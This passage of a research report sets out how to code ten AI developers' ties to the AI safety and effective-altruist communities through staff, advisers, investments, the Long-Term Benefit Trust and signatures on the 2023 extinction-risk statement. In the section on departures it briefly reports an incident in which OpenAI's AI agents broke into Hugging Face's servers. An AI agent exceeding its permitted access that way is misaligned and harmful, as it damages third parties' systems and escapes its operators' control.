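Research staff is the best main denominator of the four. It excludes the growing sales force and is large enough that one hire doesn't change the result much. Researchers are still hard to count from outside, because "member of technical staff" is a common title at AI companies for engineers, researchers and people who write policy. When the number is uncertain, the coder can divide by a low and a high estimate and report both shares. Senior leaders are too few for a percentage to mean much, so a list of who they are and where they worked is more informative.

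### Leaders and advisers

A headcount doesn't measure how much influence each person has. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, joined Anthropic in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, reported that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and on safety planning for highly advanced systems. He is one of thousands of employees, but because the scaling policy covers dangerous capabilities, his job gave him an unusually direct chance to influence the company's testing.

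A rule based on job titles would also miss him. His title was "member of technical staff", he reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and the job made him neither a senior officer nor a board member. A rule like Faccio's, which also counts close relatives of a company's leaders, would have counted him earlier, because he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Mathews and Goldman add that he and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, were once roommates. Family and friendship may explain the hire better than any general closeness between Anthropic and the safety community, although the two are hard to separate here.

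Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, so he doesn't count as a current tie for OpenAI at either coding date. He joined Anthropic a few weeks after the first date, so he can count for Anthropic only at the second. The coder would still need a recent source, since a report from February 2025 can't establish that he still worked there in December 2026. He also counts only if the list includes funders, because he came from Open Philanthropy, which gives grants and is not itself an alignment organization.

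Dan Hendrycks was already running a listed organization, the Center for AI Safety, when he advised xAI at its launch in July 2023. A headcount leaves him out because an adviser is not an employee. An adviser who can speak to the company's founder may have more influence than a full-time junior researcher, but an adviser may also have almost none, so the title alone isn't enough to judge influence.

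Companies announce new advisers more often than they announce departures. xAI's launch is good evidence that the adviser held the role in July 2023, fair evidence for the end of 2024 and poor evidence for December 2026, by which time xAI was part of SpaceX. The sensible codes are "adviser, probable" for the end of 2024 and "unknown" for December 2026, until a dated source confirms that the role continued or ended.

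OpenAI had lost board-level ties to the safety community before the first date. Its board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023 and soon rehired him. According to Fortune (2024), three board members who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) lost their seats at that time. A coder who counted only employees would have recorded no change that month.

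### When people leave

Departures show that a developer once employed people from the community, but they also reduce the number who can influence it from inside. Only people who remain on the coding date count towards the main score, but the coder should keep a separate record of who left, when, and where they went.

There are two conflicting accounts of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, which became public at the start of October 2026. OpenAI said it fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Early reports suggested that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive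 Information*, 2026).

The researchers rejected this account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Their joint letter said that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three also feared that the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement.

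A coder does not need to decide who is right. The three people are 1.5 percent of a safety staff of about 200, and they count as lost alignment staff only if they had worked at a listed organization before OpenAI. The effect on those who stayed could be larger. If OpenAI's researchers now hesitate to talk to METR, the company's ties have weakened in a way that staff shares don't measure. If OpenAI's account is correct, however, the case may show only that the company enforces its confidentiality rules, and other contacts with METR could continue as before.

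Others left by choice that autumn. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September over fears that AI could cause human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Each resignation lowers the count only if the person had come from a listed organization.

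Some people move straight back to the community. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. Anthropic lost a safety researcher, but the move still created a tie from the company to the community, because METR gained someone who knows how Anthropic works and whom to contact there.

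On 8 October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked safety-minded researchers to leave the leading AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) granted that there were real reasons to stay, chiefly better access to information and resources, but he thought that safety work inside the companies was not slowing a dangerous race enough. He has a stake in whether they leave, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he invited readers to join efforts like it.

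If many people follow his advice, the staff indicator will become harder to interpret. Anthropic could lose half of the staff it hired from alignment organizations in a year and drop towards the weakly tied group, while still running the tests those people designed. It would then wrongly look like a weakly tied company that tests without the community's influence. Recording staff shares for earlier years as well as for the coding date guards against this mistake.

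### What a career record leaves out

Former employees of an alignment organization may no longer share its outlook, if they ever did. Someone who worked at MIRI in 2014 may now think its arguments are wrong. Bengio changed in the other direction, and says he played down colleagues' warnings for years until ChatGPT appeared. Coding staff by their past jobs can't capture these changes, and coders should not try to correct for this by guessing what people believe.

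Guessing would also be unfair to the people concerned. A label such as "effective altruist" can affect how employers and colleagues treat someone, and that person can't dispute an entry in a private spreadsheet. So the coder should use only career facts that people or their employers have made public, and not infer beliefs from friendships, social media or attendance at a party. Published results need to give only totals, except for leaders and advisers whose roles are already public. The person who collected the fellowship data similarly decides on each request for the full dataset individually, because it contains personal information.

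Chinese developers are the hardest to code because English-language profiles cover few of their staff and the usual lists of source organizations are mostly American and British. When the estimate of the field's size appeared, a reader pointed out that it left out several Chinese groups, including some that describe themselves as AI safety organizations. A researcher who moved from a safety institute in Beijing to Zhipu would therefore add nothing to Zhipu's score, even if their work history were fully public. Adding Chinese organizations to the list before coding would reduce this bias, but a coder who reads Chinese would still have to search for the staff.

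### Provisional codes

No public source gives a reliable staff share for any of the ten developers, so the table uses a three-way code instead of percentages. "Tied" means there is good evidence that the developer has several former staff or fellows from listed organizations, including MATS. "Probably weak" means no such group is evident at a company where English-language records would probably reveal a large one. "Unknown" means the records are too thin even for that guess. xAI has a separate entry for its adviser at the first date.

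| Developer | 31 December 2024 | December 2026 | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tied | Tied | High | MATS names it as an employer of alumni; Karnofsky joined in January 2025 |
| OpenAI | Tied | Tied | Medium | MATS names it, but safety staff have left since 2024 |
| Google | Tied | Tied | Medium | MATS names Google DeepMind; the share of staff is uncertain |
| Microsoft | Probably weak | Probably weak | Low | MATS does not name it among its alumni's employers |
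| Meta | Probably weak | Probably weak | Low | MATS does not name it; the 2025 estimate gave its safety group about five people |
| Amazon | Probably weak | Probably weak | Low | MATS does not name it |
| xAI | Adviser only, probable | Unknown | Low | Hendrycks advised it at its launch; his later status is uncertain |
| Mistral | Probably weak | Probably weak | Low | MATS does not name it |
| DeepSeek | Unknown | Unknown | Very low | Thin public records and a list with few Chinese organizations |
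| Zhipu | Unknown | Unknown | Very low | The same reasons as for DeepSeek |

The four "probably weak" codes depend heavily on MATS's list of employers, which is incomplete, ending in "and more". A full breakdown of alumni by employer would improve the table most. If it showed a dozen former fellows on Meta's research staff, for example, Meta's code would have to change.

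## Tracing money linked to effective altruism

Money usually leaves better records than friendship or shared beliefs, but a coder still has to decide which payments tie a developer to the safety community. Effective-altruist donors gave OpenAI one large grant and helped to start Anthropic, whose founders now promise to give away far larger sums. There are four kinds of money to record, and each could change something different:

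- A grant pays for work that a company might otherwise skip, and lends the company the donor's reputation.
- Equity, meaning part-ownership, keeps a young company alive and may carry votes. It also gives the investor a reason to want the company to grow.
- Governance rights, such as a board seat, let the holder question or replace the people who decide whether to delay a model.
- Donations from a company's founders and staff may change the non-profits that receive them more than the company itself.

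### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for studying future policy problems. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money, so a measure based only on dollars would miss the grant's main purpose.

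OpenAI may also have gained the donor's public backing as a safety project. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that this was the real benefit if the sum meant little to OpenAI. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The grant could have improved OpenAI's reputation while the board seat gave Open Philanthropy influence over the company. Open Philanthropy planned to ask in later reviews whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did, which matters more for comparing developers than the size of the $30 million grant.

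The grant also grew out of existing relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers at the time, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. A coder who counts staff ties and money ties separately may therefore count one relationship twice.

The three-year term ended in 2020 and Karnofsky left the board in 2021, so OpenAI had a past tie but no current one at both coding dates. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business, according to *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a New York Times article reposted by Jacobine (2026).

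### The early investors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and has funded AI safety work for years, invested early in two of the ten developers, DeepMind and Anthropic. His stake in DeepMind ended when Google bought the company in 2014. Amodei approached him for money in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A, its first large funding round, which raised $124 million that May.

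Moskovitz invested in the same round. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, estimates that he put in $20 million to $50 million across the Series A and an earlier seed round. If all of it had gone into the Series A, it would have made up 16 to 40 percent of that round. He also served as a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote.

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, made the largest early investment in Anthropic, $500 million. Anthropic announced in April 2022 that Bankman-Fried had led its $580 million Series B. FTX therefore supplied about 86 percent of that round, and 71 percent of the $704 million that Anthropic had raised in its Series A and Series B.

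FTX went bankrupt that November. Its administrators sold the Anthropic stake in 2024 for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers, as Fortune (2025) reported. That figure probably covers only part of the stake, because the administrators sold the shares in more than one batch. FTX was no longer a shareholder by the first coding date, but Anthropic had kept the $500 million.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, instead moved their stake into a non-profit, which their spokesman declined to name, so that they would not profit from it personally. The Times dates the transfer to early 2025. Longterm Wiki dates it to November 2025 and describes a transfer of only a $500 million portion of the stake. Both dates fall between the two coding dates, so the coder can record a personal stake at the end of 2024 and a non-profit's stake in December 2026. It is less clear whether the couple kept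 any shares themselves.

### How a large stake becomes a small one

When a company issues new shares, earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it, even if they sell nothing. This is dilution. If an investor starts with a fraction s₀ of the company, and later rounds sell fractions d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, the investor is left with:

sₙ = s₀ × (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Suppose a donor buys 20 percent of a new company, which then sells 15 percent of itself in each of ten more funding rounds. The donor's stake falls to 20 × 0.85¹⁰, or about 3.9 percent.

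Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round but appears to have owned only a small share of the company by its IPO. Just before the shares began trading in November 2026, Деловые ведомости's *Состояние Яана Таллинна превысило 15 млрд евро благодаря IPO Anthropic* (2026) put his total assets at €15.5 billion, or about $17 billion. The company's value can be estimated from other shareholders' stakes. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). Together, these stakes were worth about $316 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, 2026). If 28 percent is worth that much, the whole company is worth about $1.13 trillion. Even if all of Tallinn's assets were Anthropic shares, he would own only about 1.5 percent of it.

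The percentage also depends on which shares the coder includes in the total. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) valued the company at $1.6 trillion in the same week, probably by including shares that employees have yet to receive. At that valuation, Tallinn's maximum falls to about 1.1 percent.

A donor's share of all the money raised can shrink even faster. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). FTX's $500 million, once 71 percent of the total, was by then less than 0.4 percent.

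Influence need not shrink at the same rate, because early investors can affect a company's rules before it has many other owners. Anthropic wrote the first version of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors, into the investment documents for the 2021 round that Tallinn led. This is consistent with early investors having lasting influence, but it isn't known whether they asked for the clause or the founders wanted it anyway.

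Moskovitz's experience suggests that an early stake gives an investor limited power later. He told the Times on the day Anthropic went public that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

### Choosing a rule

The choice of rule changes how many developers have a money tie. The table applies four possible rules to the known records for December 2026:

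| Rule | Developers with a tie | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An effective-altruist donor has ever given it a grant or bought its shares | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (through DeepMind) | 3 |
| Such a donor still holds its shares or pays it a grant | Anthropic | 1 |
| Such a donor holds at least 10 percent of the votes | None | 0 |
| It meets the "ever" rule, or owns part of a developer that does | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft | 5 |

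The 10 percent threshold comes from Faccio's study of political connections, and it works badly here. Amazon and Google each own more than 10 percent of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general votes. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote through a special share, well above the threshold, so under this rule Anthropic's tie would depend on whether the founders count as effective altruists.

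Counting indirect ties can also mostly measure which companies can afford to invest in AI, because it treats Amazon and Microsoft as close to the safety community on the basis of their deals with AI developers. Amazon's investment in Anthropic did not put any effective-altruist money into Amazon. Amazon might still learn about testing from a company it partly owns, though it also sells Anthropic computing power and has plenty of commercial reasons to invest. Microsoft has a tie through OpenAI and, by December 2026, through Anthropic shares as well.

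For the main score, it seems best to count only direct stakes and grants that are still in place, and to record past ones separately because the effects of early money may outlast the stake. A minimum size would help for listed companies, since otherwise a single Microsoft share owned by an effective altruist would count as a tie.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Trust holds a special class of Anthropic shares, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors but doesn't entitle it to any profits. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it planned for the number of these directors to grow to a majority of the board within four years. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

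The Trust could affect testing more directly than a small shareholder. Anthropic said, for example, that the Trust could make sure the company's leaders had incentives to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if rivals reached the market first.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and two of them ran organizations central to the community. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, which housed several effective-altruist projects. Two more had links to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Neil Buddy Shah had been one of its managing directors, and Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity GiveWell had long supported. The fifth was Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

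Christiano and Matheny had left by the end of 2024. Robinson, Shah and Bahl remained, so all three trustees at the first coding date had some link to effective altruism. In 2026 the Trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic listed his fellow trustees as Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose experience is mostly in national security, law and policy. Of the four, only Shah has a clear link to the movement.

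As those links weakened, the Trust's formal power grew. Zinner reports that since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, though one of those seats requires additional approval. Mowshowitz thinks the founders can still overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A coder should therefore record the Trust as a strong tie at the end of 2024, when its members were close to the movement but could not yet choose most of the board, and as a weak tie in December 2026. Neither rating depends on who invested in Anthropic, so the Trust should have its own column.

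### Whether Anthropic is an effective-altruist company

Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was not an expert on it and did not identify with the label, which she called "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but the movement was not a theme of the organization. Dario Amodei says he is not an effective altruist. In a 2023 podcast he said he shared some of the movement's ideas but objected to sorting people into tribes, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026).

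Some effective altruists found the remarks to Wired evasive and replied with a list of links. It included the three early investors, the trustees, and Daniela Amodei's marriage to Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* adds that Dario Amodei, Askell and Jack Clark, another co-founder, signed a pledge to give at least 10 percent of their income to effective charities. Co-founder Ben Mann published a blog post in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective-altruist conference in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

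Both sides have a point. People can take an idea from a movement without joining it, and can leave a movement they once belonged to. Thirty people are also few in a company that had 5,300 employees by November. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists, so readers could not infer from the label whose side the company takes. But the links are public, and several belong to the people who run the company. Anthropic also had an obvious commercial reason to play them down after FTX collapsed. It is probably much closer to the movement than other large AI companies are, and much less close than a charity like GiveWell.

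The coder doesn't need to decide who counts as an effective altruist, because Dario Amodei's pledge and Tallinn's shares don't depend on what anyone now calls themselves. If self-description affected the score, a company could make its ties look weaker by disavowing effective altruism in one interview.

### Money going the other way

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic shares. If the money goes to the AI safety community, the pledges will be a financial tie from the developer to the community. Early in 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth about $37.8 billion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts their value at $112 billion at the price of the November share sale. That is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to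 all its causes since 2014.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. The company matches employees' gifts of shares, but many of these employees cannot sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. The money may not go to AI safety, because effective altruists also support anti-malaria nets and animal welfare. Anthropic plans to put another 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, but has not committed the fund to safety work.

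If a large part reaches safety non-profits, they could become less willing to criticize Anthropic. Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of non-profits that might review the company's safety claims. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. The Center for AI Safety and MIRI have not published policies on donations from employees of leading AI companies.

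A coder should record pledges to listed safety organizations separately from payments, and keep both out of the score for influence on the developer. The coder should include only pledges and payments by current leaders and staff. Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta, and became the biggest funder of AI safety non-profits. If gifts by founders who have left counted, Meta would look like one of the developers closest to the community.

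### Provisional codes

"Current" means a donor linked to effective altruism directly funds the developer or owns part of it on the coding date. "Past only" means such funding or ownership has ended. "Indirect only" means the developer's known link is through its stake in another developer. "Unchecked" does not mean "none"; it means nobody has yet searched the developer's investors and donors for this coding.

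| Developer | 31 December 2024 | December 2026 | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Current | Current | High | Tallinn and Moskovitz invested early; a non-profit now holds at least part of Moskovitz's stake |
| OpenAI | Past only | Past only | High | The $30 million grant and the board seat had both ended by 2021 |
| Google | Past only | Past only | Medium | Tallinn's DeepMind stake ended in 2014; Google also owns part of Anthropic |
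| Microsoft | Indirect only | Indirect only | Medium | It backs OpenAI and, by December 2026, also owned Anthropic shares |
| Amazon | Indirect only | Indirect only | Medium | It owns part of Anthropic |
| Meta | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | Moskovitz's later gifts do not count as funding for Meta |
| xAI | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | Needs a search of investors before and after the SpaceX merger |
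| Mistral | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | Needs a search of its funding rounds |
| DeepSeek | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | Needs a search of Chinese-language ownership records |
| Zhipu | Unchecked | Unchecked | None | Needs a search of Chinese-language ownership records |

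## Reading signatures on the 2023 extinction-risk statement

Signatures are easier to trace than money because the Center for AI Safety publishes the names of people who signed its 2023 statement. Turning those names into a score for a company is harder, because the signers are individuals and several of the best-known ones have changed employers.

The center released the one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the organizers kept it to 22 words because the signers did not necessarily agree on what the threat from AI would look like or how to stop it. Dan Hendrycks said that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message. Signing therefore did not commit anyone to a policy or any company to testing its models.

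Anyone could ask to sign through a form on the Center for AI Safety's website, which asked for a name, work email, job title and affiliation, and had a box for AI scientists to tick. The center verified signers by email or personal contact, according to its press release. This makes forged signatures unlikely, but it doesn't mean that a signer's employer approved. The organizers published only names they considered notable enough, so a missing name is good evidence that an executive did not sign but little evidence that a junior engineer didn't.

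### From people to companies

A coder could use any of three rules to count a company as tied: its chief executive signed, any executive or co-founder signed, or any employee signed. Another option is to count signers per thousand research staff. The table uses the employer printed beside each name on two copies of the list, one from the day after release and one from October 2024. Both copies end with a "Show More" button that may hide further names, so the counts are minimums.

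| Developer | Chief executive signed | Executive or co-founder signed | Employees listed, 31 May 2023 | Employees listed, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 10 | 15 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 15 | 29 |
| Google | Google DeepMind's only | Yes | About 38 | About 86 |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| xAI | No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| Meta | No | No | 0 | 2 |
| Amazon | No | No | 0 | 0 |
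| Mistral | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Zhipu | No | No | 0 | 0 |

On the October 2024 list, three developers have ties to the AI safety community if only chief executives' signatures count, five if any executive's or co-founder's signature counts, and six if any employee's does.

The three chief executives are Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis runs only part of Google, and Sundar Pichai, who runs all of it, is not on the list. It seems reasonable to count Hassabis because his laboratory makes most of the Gemini models, but then the rule should also count the head of AI at any other large company. Elon Musk is also absent, although he signed a March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development. No executives at the major AI companies supported that letter, according to the Los Angeles Times'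 *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023).

Counting other executives and co-founders adds Microsoft and xAI to the list, but not Meta. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, both signed, as did the xAI co-founders Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu. IT Brew (2023) reported that Meta's best-known AI researcher, Yann LeCun, did not sign, although the two scientists who shared the Turing Award with him did. CIO Dive found no signers from Amazon when the statement came out, and there were still none in October 2024.

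If a signature from any employee is enough to show a tie to the safety community, Meta qualifies because one research scientist and one director of marketing science signed. Like a raw count of staff signatures, this rule favours large companies. One of Microsoft's seven signers works at its subsidiary Nuance and has no obvious connection to Microsoft's AI models.

A rate per thousand research staff would correct for size, but it requires a headcount from the same time as the signatures. For example, AI company employees signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, 2026) quoted a count of signatures that used LinkedIn headcounts from the day of the statement's release. By that count, 546 of 5,567 Anthropic employees had signed, or 98 per thousand, compared with 33 at OpenAI and 19 at Google DeepMind.

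Dividing the 2023 signers by these 2026 headcounts gives 8.4 per thousand for Google, 2.8 for OpenAI and 2.7 for Anthropic. Anthropic falls from first place to last, mainly because it was far smaller in 2023. xAI launched with about a dozen people, so its two signers would give it roughly 170 per thousand. No public source gives research headcounts for all ten developers in 2023, so this rule can't produce a full set of codes.

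The best main rule is to count a signature from any executive or co-founder. This rule covers people who can influence a company's testing and doesn't depend on headcounts. Board members are a borderline case. Adam D'Angelo signed as both the chief executive of Quora and a member of OpenAI's board, and the Future of Life Institute counts him among OpenAI's signers. Including board members would not change how OpenAI is coded, because Altman signed as well.

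### Names added after the release

People kept signing the statement after its release. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, appears on the later copy of the list but not on the one from 31 May 2023. The May copy has nobody from xAI or Meta, and only Scott and Horvitz from Microsoft.

xAI's two signers joined the list at different times. When the company launched in July 2023, *What does the launch of x.ai mean for AI safety* found only Wu's name on it. By October 2024 Babuschkin was eleventh, between Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, which means that a name near the top is not necessarily an early one.

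The center also edited at least one entry. Both copies list Audrey Tang as Taiwan's digital minister, but they word the title differently. The British peer Des Browne is on the early copy but not among the visible names on the later one. A coder should therefore save a dated copy of the list for each coding date, rather than assume that today's page matches the one reporters saw in 2023.

Mistral was about a month old when the statement came out, and DeepSeek did not become a company until July 2023. Their founders could have signed later, as xAI's did, but they missed the weeks when the organizers were recruiting hardest. Missing signatures are therefore weaker evidence about Mistral and DeepSeek than about Amazon, which was already a large company selling AI.

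Zhipu already existed when the statement came out. Two academics from Tsinghua University, where Zhipu's founder Jie Tang is a professor, were among the first signatories, and researchers at ByteDance and SenseTime signed later. People at Chinese companies could therefore sign, but it isn't known whether anyone asked Zhipu's leaders to.

### Signers who changed jobs

A coder also has to decide whether to count a signature toward the company where the signer worked at the time or the one where they work now. The coder can't use the published list to decide, because the Center for AI Safety does not keep signers' employers up to date. In January 2026 its page still listed Mustafa Suleyman at Inflection AI, which he had left for Microsoft almost two years earlier.

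| Signer | Employer on the list | 31 December 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Dawn Song | University of California, Berkeley | Berkeley | Meta |
| Igor Babuschkin | xAI | xAI | River AI |
| Tony Wu | xAI | xAI | Reportedly left xAI |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | Safe Superintelligence | Safe Superintelligence |
| Mira Murati | OpenAI | Had left OpenAI | Thinking Machines |
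| John Schulman | OpenAI | Anthropic | Thinking Machines |

If signatures follow people, xAI loses its tie to the safety community between the end of 2024 and December 2026, while Meta gains one. At the end of 2024, xAI had two co-founders who had signed the statement, and Meta had no executive who had. In June 2026, Meta made Song, a signatory, its vice-president of AI research (Hale, 2026, *'The goal is not to replace humans'*). If the reports about Wu are right, xAI had no co-founder who had signed by December 2026. If signatures instead stay with the employer on the list, xAI has a tie at both dates and Meta has none at either.

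The other moves matter less. OpenAI lost Sutskever, Murati and Schulman during 2024 but kept Altman and Zaremba, so it remains tied. Schulman spent a few months at Anthropic, which already had at least six signatories among its co-founders and executives. Suleyman's move doesn't change Microsoft's classification if any executive counts, because Scott and Horvitz had already signed. But if only the person who runs a company's AI work counts, as with Hassabis at Google, his arrival changes Microsoft from weakly tied to tied at both dates.

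The Future of Life Institute stops counting a signature for a company once the signer leaves, at least for OpenAI. Its 2025 index lists Altman, D'Angelo and Zaremba as OpenAI's signers and omits the three leaders who had left. This matches this report's approach to staff, which counts only people still at the company on the coding date. It also measures influence better, since Sutskever can no longer push from inside OpenAI to delay a model.

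Song's case is less clear because she signed as a professor, three years before Meta hired her. Her signature doesn't suggest that Meta endorsed the statement, but it does mean that one of Meta's research leaders has publicly taken extinction risk seriously. The coder should count her and note that she signed before joining Meta. A researcher studying why companies began testing in 2023 or 2024 should instead use signatories' employers at that time, because someone who joined a company in 2026 can't have caused it to start testing earlier.

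Tracking where every signer works would take much more work, because several hundred people signed and Amazon or Mistral may have hired some of them without announcing it. Tracking only executives and co-founders is practical because their moves usually make the news.

### What a signature is evidence of

A signature might reflect a belief in extinction risk, a wish to look responsible, or contact with the organizers. Only contact counts as a tie in this report, although belief can lead to ties.

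A signature is weaker evidence of belief than the statement's wording suggests. Two days after the release, the well-known security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction". Some busy executives may also have signed without believing the central claim.

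Signatories' views can also change after they sign. The Future of Life Institute records that Altman urged the US Senate in 2023 to require federal licences and outside audits for AI. In 2025 he told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

Critics said from the start that companies signed as a form of marketing. The Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant had already argued in March 2023 that talk of an AI apocalypse served Altman's marketing strategy. When the statement appeared, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz suggested that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The newspaper noted that social media companies had asked for rules and then had a say when lawmakers wrote them. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) quoted a critic named Lomas, who noted that the statement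 did not call for a pause, which might have frozen OpenAI's lead.

The usual reply to the marketing charge is Alexander's point that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg talked openly about the danger when they sought money for DeepMind, more than a decade before the statement. HeraldNet's *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself* uses this story to support the charge, because investors funded them. But the story fits sincere belief just as well, because a founder who only wanted funding could have left the danger out.

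More recent evidence suggests that the signatories were sincere, at least the researchers among them. Evan Hubinger, who signed in 2023 and now leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed a colleague's warnings in September 2026. He wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade, as Fortune (2026) reported. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. These statements would be strange marketing for a company about to sell shares to the public. They are weaker evidence about chief executives, who have more reason to care about a company's image.

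Even if only a few companies signed the statement for marketing reasons, this matters when comparing signers with non-signers. A company that wants to look careful has the same reason to sign a statement as to publish safety tests. Signers would then publish more safety tests than non-signers even if the safety community had influenced neither decision.

A signature is most useful as evidence of contact with the statement's organizers, and early signatures are better evidence of this than later ones. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that there were more than 350 signers on the first day, so the organizers and their friends must have approached many of them beforehand. After the release, people could find the form through the news. Scott and Horvitz of Microsoft probably had some contact with the organizers, while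 Microsoft's later signers may have had none.

Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI is separate evidence of contact and may explain why two of the company's founders signed. If so, the signatures and the role come from one relationship and should not count twice. Similarly, Holden Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz signed in roles outside Anthropic, but they already count towards its ties through staffing or funding.

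### Comparing later statements

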